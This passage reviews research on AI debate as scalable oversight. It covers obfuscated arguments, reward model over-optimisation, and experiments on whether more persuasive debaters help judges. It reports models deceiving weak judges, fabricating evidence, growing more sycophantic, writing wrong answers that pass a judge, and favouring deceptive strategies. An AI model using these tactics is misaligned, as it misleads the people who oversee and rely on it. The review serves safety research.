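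In other debates, the judge's view stays unstable until the end. If the question is whether the number of loose bolts is odd, a single unseen bolt can reverse the answer. A judge who expects almost every remaining bolt to be tight will be very confident in her answer after seeing a loose one, then reverse it when she sees the next. A preference model that scores such a debate partway through could predict her current opinion perfectly without providing useful information about the final answer.

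A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. Before anyone mentions the problem, the two possibilities balance out and the judge can ignore both. Once she hears about the problem, the honest debater has to spend one or more rounds explaining the solution. If the debate ends first, the judge decides based on a false impression.

Judges do better when each argument is independent evidence. The judge's log-odds are then her starting log-odds plus the strength of each piece of evidence she hears, and each side's best strategy is to use its strongest pieces. Suppose the right side has ten arguments worth 0.5 each, the wrong side has two worth 1.5 each, and each side presents one per round until it runs out. The evidence totals +2, so a judge who started at even odds and heard all of it would give the right answer 88%. After two rounds,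 she has heard 1.0 for it and 3.0 against, and gives it 12%. She reaches 50% after six rounds and 88% only after ten. A preference model trained on short debates would learn to predict that the wrong side's style of argument wins, which would be correct for short debates.

Swapping the speaking order is a partial check. In feature debate, the last speaker has an advantage. If optimal play leaves the judge with a final belief of 30% in one order and 70% in the other, an optimal answer can be wrong by at least 20 points, half the difference. But a debate can pass this check and still mislead the judge, as the example with independent evidence does after two rounds.

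All these results assume a judge who updates her beliefs correctly, except that she ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing their evidence. Kovařík and Carey warn that with a biased judge, the worst cases they describe might become normal. Debaters might also find the equivalent of a software bug in a human judge, or sway her with promises and threats that she believes, even if they couldn't carry them out.

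### Flaws that neither debater can find

In feature debate, both sides know everything relevant. Real debaters have limited knowledge and computing power. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes obfuscated arguments, which exploit those limits.

A debater can build a persuasive argument for an answer whether or not the answer is right. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, after many repetitions the debater has probably collected several false premises without knowing which they are.

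In a simplified example, two debaters argue over whether RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice, is prime. The honest debater shows that it fails a reliable primality test. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below $X$ and no factor above $X$. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the proof behind the test must contain a mistake somewhere.

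Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But they could build dishonest arguments without such a weakness for all the physics questions they were studying.

The judge sees a long argument that one debater says is almost certainly sound and the other says has a flaw somewhere. Every step she checks will be correct if the argument is honest, but so will almost every step if it is dishonest. If one step in 100 is flawed, checking five at random finds the flaw 5% of the time. She can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones were long too. Two honest arguments in the physics debates had about 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument written out. If she is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps, she should be about 74% sure of the conclusion, and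 if she is 95% sure of each, only about 21%.

A preference model trained on this judge's verdicts would give the honest and dishonest arguments similar scores. Training it on more of her verdicts wouldn't help, because she can't tell the arguments apart.

In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still described avoiding obfuscated arguments as an area of active research. Prover-estimator debate, published two months later, changes who has to locate the flaw in such an argument. One debater, Alice, breaks her claim into parts, and the other, Bob, gives each part a probability. Alice then has to identify a probability that is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she can't do this reliably, and Bob wins.

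*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, simplifies the procedure. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one part of it to dispute. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true because most papers on the subject support it. If she says two thirds of them do but fewer than half really do, Bob can check one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a 25% chance of finding that it doesn't support the claim. If she says 50 out of 99 do, one miscounted paper could reverse the conclusion. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him reject the argument for being too sensitive.

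Bob's chance of success shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With a 25% chance at each of three levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom at least one time in 64, so the debate has to run many times. This is still much less work than checking every claim, since splitting each claim into 99 parts three times produces about 970,000 claims.

Under both protocols, a correct argument also loses if it depends on every step being exactly right and Alice has no more robust argument. The researchers consider this sensible when each step relies on imprecise human judgment. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check in this way. The proofs also treat human judgment as an oracle, a source whose answers are taken as given. If people answer the last small question wrongly, their mistake will affect the answer to the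 original question.

### When the model is wrong and when the people are

If a preference model replaces those people, it adds mistakes of its own. Its score for an argument then has three parts:

$$\text{score} = c\,t + r + e$$

The term $e$ is the model's error in predicting people's judgments. A false argument can score highly because $e$ is large, in which case people would not have accepted it, or because $r$ is large, in which case the model has correctly predicted that they would.

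Preference models can often mispredict what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested these models on answers that isolated superficial features, and their predictions didn't match the majority preference in 39.4% of the evaluations. The paper also found that these features appeared unevenly in the answers people had chosen and rejected in the training data. A model can therefore make errors by applying a pattern in real preferences too widely.

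Human mistakes are harder to remove because the model is supposed to copy people. Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose 70% of people prefer argument A, and one recorded verdict in ten is flipped at random. A then wins 66% of the recorded verdicts, so the model's scores for the two arguments move closer together, but A still scores higher.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that errors that all lean the same way behave differently from errors that don't. Suppose two arguments are equally good, but people choose one 53% of the time instead of 50% because it sounds more confident. A Bradley-Terry model that fits this preference exactly scores the confident argument 0.12 higher. A program that always keeps the higher-scoring argument would then never choose the plainer one, even though people still choose it 47% of the time.

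A small bias among judges can thus become a large one in the debater. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Light optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeable answers score higher on average, but the highest-scoring answers matter most under heavy optimisation, so a few unusual ones can reverse the change in how often the model agrees.

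*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other features that reward models favour, including overconfidence and invented supporting details. A debater could use many of these for either side. The paper also cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback defended wrong answers with more convincing fabricated or selective evidence. People approved of the models' answers more, but the answers' correctness barely changed.

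Most of this evidence concerns chatbot answers rather than debates, where an opponent might expose an invented detail. The opponent helps less if the judge likes confident arguments and both debaters know it, because the debater with the wrong answer can argue more confidently.

Collecting more verdicts from the same kind of judge reduces $e$ but does not change $r$. If anything, a more accurate model makes it easier to find rhetoric that persuades the judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the same distinction and mentions a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

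### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how prediction error grows when a developer pushes a score up. Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels. They then selected answers, or trained a model to write answers, to raise a small model's score, and scored the results with the gold model. The experiment defined quality as the gold model's score, so it measures the effect of $e$ alone.

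The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. The researchers tracked this against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new answers have moved from what the language model originally wrote. For best-of-N it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

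where $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly it wears off. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and choosing two values of $\beta$ for illustration gives these gains:

| Drafts | KL | Gain with $\beta = 0.2$ | Gain with $\beta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

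Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so choosing among 1,000 drafts with a poor scorer can lose nearly everything gained by choosing among 16. The researchers fitted the formula on up to 1,000 answers and tested its prediction at 60,000, so it is more credible than a curve fitted only to existing data. For reinforcement learning, they found a slightly different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$.

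Random error alone can't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, quality rises on average by half as much as the score. The calculation of best-of-N gains from a correlation $\rho$ works the same way, so it never predicts a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the model learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it even when answers are far too long.

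They also describe the danger that a model being trained could deliberately manipulate the scorer. Their experiment could not show this because their GPT-3 models weren't capable of it, and they warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that are.

Training methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold model. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Penalising length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

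In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. Arnesen and colleagues had only 1,611 human-judged transcripts, but they started from a much more capable model, so the threshold may not apply to their model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In a simplified setting where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average gain is at most

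$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of $K$ and the logarithm sets the limit. If $K$ is smaller, the developer could gain from optimising harder. If the logarithm is smaller, the data set the limit, so optimising harder can't raise it and risks over-optimisation.

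Gains from more data come slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, by only 41%. The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, training small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score for each data size followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, although $\ln M$ fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. They haven't yet tested the result with human preferences.

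For best-of-N, $K$ is roughly $\ln N - 1$, so the number of drafts worth generating should grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A debate developer with a few hundred human verdicts has little reason to choose among thousands of drafts. A developer who respects this limit can still be selecting for rhetoric because, under the formula, anything the judges prefer is a gain.

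## Experiments in which two sides argue

Many experiments compare judges who read a debate with judges who get less help. Fewer experiments vary how persuasive the debaters are. This is the more important test for a preference model because developers use the model's score to make debaters more persuasive. If judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive, a developer can train debaters on the score without knowing the correct answers.

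In two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, people argued about the *QuALITY* stories for one or two turns, and the arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Later experiments hid the story from the judge, and most replaced the human debaters with language models.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, adding best-of-N selection or critique and refinement to some. They prompted GPT-4-Turbo to score the drafts and judge the debates, without using human verdicts. They fitted Elo ratings to matches between different debaters on 291 questions. On another 400 questions, they had each debater argue against a copy of itself and measured how often the judge was right. Debaters with higher ratings made the judge more accurate.

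The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for defending right answers, $E^C$, and wrong ones, $E^I$. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the predicted judge accuracy depends only on the gap between the two ratings:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E^I - E^C)/400}}$$

A 200-point gap between the debater's ratings for defending right and wrong answers, for example, gives 76% judge accuracy. If selection raises both ratings by 50 points, the debater becomes more persuasive but the judge's accuracy stays the same. Accuracy improves only if the rating for right answers rises more than the rating for wrong ones, as it did in these debates.

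The table compares judges who saw only the question with judges who had help from GPT-4-Turbo, using best-of-16 selection.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. The human figures come from 21 judges who had passed a training phase. Their errors after a debate came most often from weak arguments by the debater with the right answer, who had usually chosen poor quotations. Michael and colleagues had seen human debaters make the same mistake. These errors suggest that better debaters could still raise accuracy. But the human judges in this comparison all read debates by debaters of the same strength, so the result doesn't show whether people judge more accurately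 as debaters become more persuasive.

Among model judges, part of the correlation between rating and accuracy may come from comparing strong models with weak ones, rather than from selecting persuasive arguments. The strongest predictor of a debater's rating was its underlying language model, with GPT-4-Turbo rated highest, and a stronger model probably finds better evidence as well as writing more convincingly.

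Arnesen and colleagues avoided this problem by following one small model, Llama 3 8B, through debate training. Its reward came from a judge that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. The debater won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself at the start of training and 67% at the end. The judge's accuracy in self-play debates rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers hadn't rewarded the debater for accuracy or trained the judge on its speeches, so this gain was a side effect of learning to win. The gain was small compared with the increase in win rate, which suggests that much of what the debater learned helped it argue for either answer, right or wrong.

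The 2023 Anthropic experiment had been less encouraging. When the judge was also trained on the correct answers, its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and to 77.7% after 50. A comparison judge that trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had probably learned to use the arguments better. But stronger debaters didn't clearly make any given version of the judge more accurate, so the improvement seems to have come from training the judge rather than from more persuasive speeches.

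In the same experiment, accuracy fell sharply when the debater with the wrong answer was much stronger than its opponent. Training made the judge less vulnerable to this. The problem doesn't show up in self-play because the two sides are always equally skilled.

### More persuasive consultants

In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Some of this decline is a matter of arithmetic. Let $c$ be the share of consultants with the right answer that the judge believes, and $w$ the share with the wrong answer. Each kind appears half the time, so the consultants' win rate $W$ and the judge's accuracy $A$ are

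$$W = \frac{c + w}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{c + (1 - w)}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + c - W$$

Since $c$ can't exceed 1, $A$ can't exceed $1.5 - W$. A judge who believes 90% of consultants is right at most 60% of the time, however good the arguments are. Arnesen and colleagues note that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the earlier study agreed with its strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Self-play debates don't have this limit, because the average win rate stays at 50% however persuasive the debaters become.

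Khan and colleagues offer another reason for the decline. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so the models start out better at defending right answers than wrong ones. Selection can then improve the wrong side more, perhaps by favoring deceptive arguments that the model wouldn't usually write.

The judge that Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts was much harder to convince. It believed the consultant 36% of the time before persuasion training and about half the time afterwards. Its accuracy had plenty of room to rise or fall, but they found no clear change. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, training would have raised the share of right consultants the judge believed from 54% to 68%, and the share of wrong ones from 18% to 32%, an increase of about 14 points in each case. So making a lone speaker more persuasive doesn't always make the judge less accurate, but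 it didn't improve accuracy in either study.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) analysed open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it picks as correct. On reading tasks, the model picked the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 88%. Judges were more accurate on these tasks with open consultancy than with a debate in which one side had chosen its answer.

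In the other 12%, judges were far more likely to follow a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer than a debater who had, because the debater had an opponent. A developer who trained on the consultancy verdicts would reward the model for most of its mistakes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a similar trade-off for model judges on Covid and climate claims. Consultants helped the judges most when they had the right answer and hurt them most when they had the wrong one, while the judges' accuracy varied less with debate.

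### Evidence and rebuttal

The original case for debate relies on each side exposing the other's mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues tested how much this contributes by changing one thing at a time:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points come from hearing the case for both answers and reading the two cases together. Rebuttal can explain at most the other two, and part of those may be due to differences in training, since the consultants had never learned to argue against anyone. One-turn debates, in which neither side could respond to the other, gave the same accuracy as two-turn debates.

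Competition changed how the model argued. By the end of debate training, its speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The consultant's speeches contained 70% fewer, although this drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. An unsupported claim probably looks weaker beside a well-supported one, so debate training rewarded finding evidence in a way that consultant training did not.

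Other results also suggest that debate works in these experiments mainly by bringing more evidence to the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues shortened their debates from three turns to one and found no significant change in accuracy. Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters after each round, and the judges did no better than those who read a finished transcript. Bringing more evidence to the judge is useful, but these results don't show that a debater can expose a subtle flaw in an argument whose evidence the judge has already seen.

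Rebuttal had a clearer benefit in the mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in 2026, in which Bob criticised Alice's solutions. The players learned to exploit the judge's mistakes sooner when the judge was weaker, but letting Alice answer Bob's critique offset this. A weak judge may be unable to tell whether an objection is sound, in which case a reply gives it more information.

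### Problems the judge can see in full

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions. Three involved a text that the judge couldn't see. Five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one combined text with images. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model. They used best-of-4 selection, in which the same model was prompted to pick the most persuasive of four drafts, so the selection again didn't use human verdicts.

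Debate was more accurate than consultancy across all three types of task. But the judges could also have tried to answer by themselves, and compared with that, debate helped much less on the text questions where they could see everything:

| Judge | Hidden text | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
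| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, may not have been able to follow the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no extra knowledge. The two judges in between are the best guide to how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and they gained little or nothing.

The researchers also compared five debaters. All of them did better when defending the right answer, as Khan and colleagues had found. On reading tasks, this advantage was slightly larger for more persuasive debaters, and judges were more accurate. When the judge could see everything, the advantage showed no clear trend and accuracy varied less between debaters. Selecting the most persuasive of four drafts from Gemini Pro 1.5 made it better at winning, as measured by its Elo rating, but didn't significantly improve judge accuracy.

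Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see the whole problem, and they too found a benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that is worse at this can still argue well, but its arguments give the judge little useful information.

The mathematics experiment tested whether debate helps when it is part of training. The prompted judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. In the comparison run, Alice trained against this judge without a critic. Her reward kept rising after her accuracy started to fall, because she was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

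The researchers followed this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well the judge separates right solutions from wrong ones:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{b - as}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,s(1-s)}}$$

Here $s$ is the share of solutions that are right, $a$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $b$ is the share that are both right and accepted. The MCC is 1 if the judge accepts exactly the right solutions, and 0 if it accepts right and wrong ones equally often. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. If Alice becomes more convincing, the judge might accept 68 right solutions and 24 wrong ones. Her success rate rises from 72% to 92%, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

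The MCC fell steadily during training without Bob but stayed stable for much longer with him. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained her on the correct answers. With debate, her accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer who trains on a judge's verdicts usually has no correct answers to check against, and so can't tell when to stop.

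Other researchers had more mixed results in 2026. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues used best-of-N selection instead of training. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's most successful critiques raised it only slightly further.

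### New evidence from human judges

The newest experiments with people, run by Carro and colleagues for an October 2026 study, don't rely on a hidden text either. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in 2025, argued both sides. The judges, who weren't experts in these subjects, each chose a statement, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, and then chose again.

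Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant change. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. Because the debate group started below 50%, its accuracy would have risen even if people had guessed at random after reading, so the 16-point rise probably overstates how much they learned from the arguments. The final 57.6% is also far below the 88% that people reached with hidden stories and verified quotations.

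The researchers also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the change was far from statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the judges had learned something general.

Model judges gave mixed results on the same material. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so there were fewer wrong answers for it to correct and more right ones it could change.

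Another risk appeared in panels of similar judges, where a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different kinds of judges. The researchers conclude that wrong positions may be more persuasive when the two sides are otherwise equal, whereas debate needs right positions to be more persuasive.

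Carro and colleagues did not select or train the debaters for persuasiveness. Their study supports debate as a way to help people, but it does not show whether raising a preference score would have helped them more.

### Rewarding persuasion or rewarding truth

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compares the two goals directly. The researchers wrote 35 short prompts, each describing a debating strategy, in seven families that included rational argument, emotional appeal and deception. The strategies competed over 20 generations. In each one, the weaker half of each family dropped out and a language model wrote variants of the survivors. Qwen 2.5 models served as the debaters, the judge and the writer of new strategies. The debates were over questions about hidden stories.

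In the persuasion version, a strategy survived by winning debates. In the truth version, the researchers scored pairs of strategies by how often they led the judge to the correct answer, so the two sides worked together. They then measured the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones. The table shows this gap in percentage points for models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, with the persuasion figure first and the truth figure second.

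| Training questions | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion had the lower gap in ten of the twelve cases. The largest difference, 13.9 points, came from the smallest model with three training questions. With 100 questions, the largest difference was about three points, and truth had the lower gap for the 32B model.

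The gap is a poor measure of which goal a developer should choose, because a strategy that is equally bad on old and new questions has a gap of zero. The paper also counts −7.1 as better than 2.6, although a strategy that does seven points better on new questions was most likely tested on easier ones. And the persuasion version never used the correct answers, so it couldn't overfit to them. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, training on a judge's verdicts also left a smaller gap between training and new problems than training on the correct answers did, but training on the correct answers produced the more accurate model.

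A more useful finding is that the persuasion strategies often matched or beat the truth strategies on new questions. This would make persuasion a reasonable substitute when nobody knows the correct answers.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.89 between a strategy's Elo rating and judge accuracy for the 7B model with ten training questions. This correlation covers all seven families of strategies, including one that they deliberately kept inept as a control. Including terrible debaters strengthens such a correlation, and the result is little evidence of whether accuracy keeps rising among good ones.

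In one run, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. One of the original deceptive prompts was simply "You lie". The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't optimise for persuasion alone.

### When debaters don't believe what they argue

Whether a debater believes its answer is a separate question from whether the answer is true. To study sincerity, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used moral dilemmas and other contested questions with no agreed answer. They asked four models for their opinions several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's opinion stayed the same. The models then argued both sides in debates judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model.

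All four debaters had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may have already agreed with the debaters. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge shared most of the debaters' opinions, sincere arguments would have won more often even if they were no better.

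The researchers also had GPT-5-chat, an OpenAI model, compare individual arguments without knowing which ones their author believed. It preferred the insincere arguments and rated them clearer and more relevant for all four models. These arguments also tended to cite more evidence. The debate verdicts favoured the sincere arguments, so a developer who trained debaters on the quality ratings would reward the kind of argument that lost more debates. Neither the ratings nor the verdicts came from a scorer trained on human verdicts, so the study can't show which is closer to what people would choose.

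In some of the debates, the researchers gave a model a description of the judge's supposed values, written to conflict with the model's own, and let it pick a side. The models often switched to the side that this judge would prefer. A debater that can choose its answer may therefore learn to pick the one the judge already favors, leaving its opponent to argue against the judge's opinion.

Rhetorical style can also sway a judge towards a false answer. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) found this with five open models in single-turn debates between a factual answer and persuasive misinformation. The paper's measure gives more weight to cases where the misled judge was confident, because a confident mistake would also be a strong training signal.

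### Why the results differ

The main experiments on persuasiveness differ in what raised it and in who did the scoring:

| Study | What made debaters more persuasive | Scorer | Effect on judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Anthropic experiment | Training and best-of-N | Judge model, also trained on correct answers in one version | No clear effect |
| Khan and colleagues | Stronger models, best-of-N, critiques | Prompted model | Rose |
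| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Stronger models and best-of-4 | Prompted model | Rose on reading tasks, little change elsewhere |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Training | Model tuned on human verdicts | Rose by 4 points |
| *Optimizing for Persuasion* | Evolved strategies | Prompted model | Rose |

Differences in the task probably explain most of the disagreement. A judge who can't see the story learns something from every verified quotation, and the debater with the right answer usually has better quotations to choose from, so searching harder for persuasive evidence tends to help the judge reach the right answer. A judge who can already see the whole problem needs a debater to point out what the judge has missed. The debater can do that only if it has noticed the point itself, and making it more persuasive doesn't guarantee that it will notice more.

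The experiments also chose from different numbers of drafts, and best-of-4 raises the expected score by only a little over half as much as best-of-16. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had the debater's own model choose the draft, whereas Khan and colleagues used a scorer that matched their main judge. Weak selection might partly explain why Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no benefit from best-of-4, though the chosen drafts did win more debates.

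Judges may also need training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly rather than to judge debates. In their experiments, asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters'. The Anthropic team got more accurate verdicts after training the judge on correct answers, as did Arnesen and colleagues after training theirs on human verdicts.

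Practice won't help if the judge is too much less capable than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study of four oversight games in which a weaker system tried to supervise a stronger one. For a given gap in Elo ratings, debate succeeded more often than the other games, but its success rate also fell as the stronger system improved.

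## Experiments in which one speaker persuades

Arnesen and colleagues had 1,611 human-judged transcripts for training a judge. Research on political persuasion has produced a scorer trained on about 35 times as many conversations, although only one side in each was trying to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with UK adults about 707 political issues, such as whether the country should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025, and the newest models they tested date from that spring.

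Each participant rated a policy on three scales from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated the policy again. The model was instructed to win support for an assigned position without revealing that goal. A control group talked with a model about a non-political topic, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

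### A scorer trained on changes of opinion

Hackenburg and colleagues built and used their scorer in four steps:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment and cut each one off after every turn, so that a three-turn conversation became three training examples.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to read each partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be.
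3. They also trained it to predict the person's next reply, whether the person would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how the person would rate the conversation afterwards. These extra tasks helped prevent overfitting.
4. In the next two experiments, a model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn. The scorer rated them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This method also uses best-of-N, but its scorer learned from people's measured opinions, unlike the prompted scorer of Khan and colleagues. The scorer also learned to predict the end of a conversation from the middle, so it didn't need a dummy reply.

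The table gives the persuasive effect of each model with and without selection:

| Model | Candidates | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
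| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 |

For the two open Llama models, selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points on average. The smaller Llama model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the commercial models, selection had no measurable effect with 12 candidates (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points with 20. The weighted average effect across the two experiments was 0.63 points.

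The number of candidates probably doesn't explain much of this difference. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 12 averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.87. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, which gave the scorer less to choose from. All the candidates at a given turn also followed the same prompted strategy, so the scorer could never choose a story over a list of statistics. They therefore think their results understate what such a scorer could do.

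The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate successful conversations. They used a regression to predict each person's final rating from their starting opinion and background, then kept the quarter of conversations in which the rating exceeded the prediction by the most. Training on 9,270 of these raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. One person's final rating is a noisy measure of how persuasive a conversation was, and some of the selected conversations probably scored well because the listener was agreeable. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations and could average out more of this noise.

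Giving models or the scorer information about the listener, such as age, party and reasons for the initial opinion, helped very little, adding 0.43 points on average across all the methods the researchers tried. Changes of opinion seem to depend much less on who is listening than the website votes that Kornilova and colleagues studied do, which is a reason to train a scorer on changes of opinion instead of votes.

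The tests used new conversations, but the issues came from the same list as those in many of the training conversations. So the tests don't show how well the scorer would work on unfamiliar issues.

### More claims and more false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and they counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, the accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate.

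On the Llama models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Both changes increase the number of false claims. Suppose a model makes five claims per conversation and 75% are accurate, so 1.25 are false. After selection it would make 6.15 claims and 72.8% would be accurate, so 1.67 would be false. The listener would hear about a third more false claims and about a fifth more true ones.

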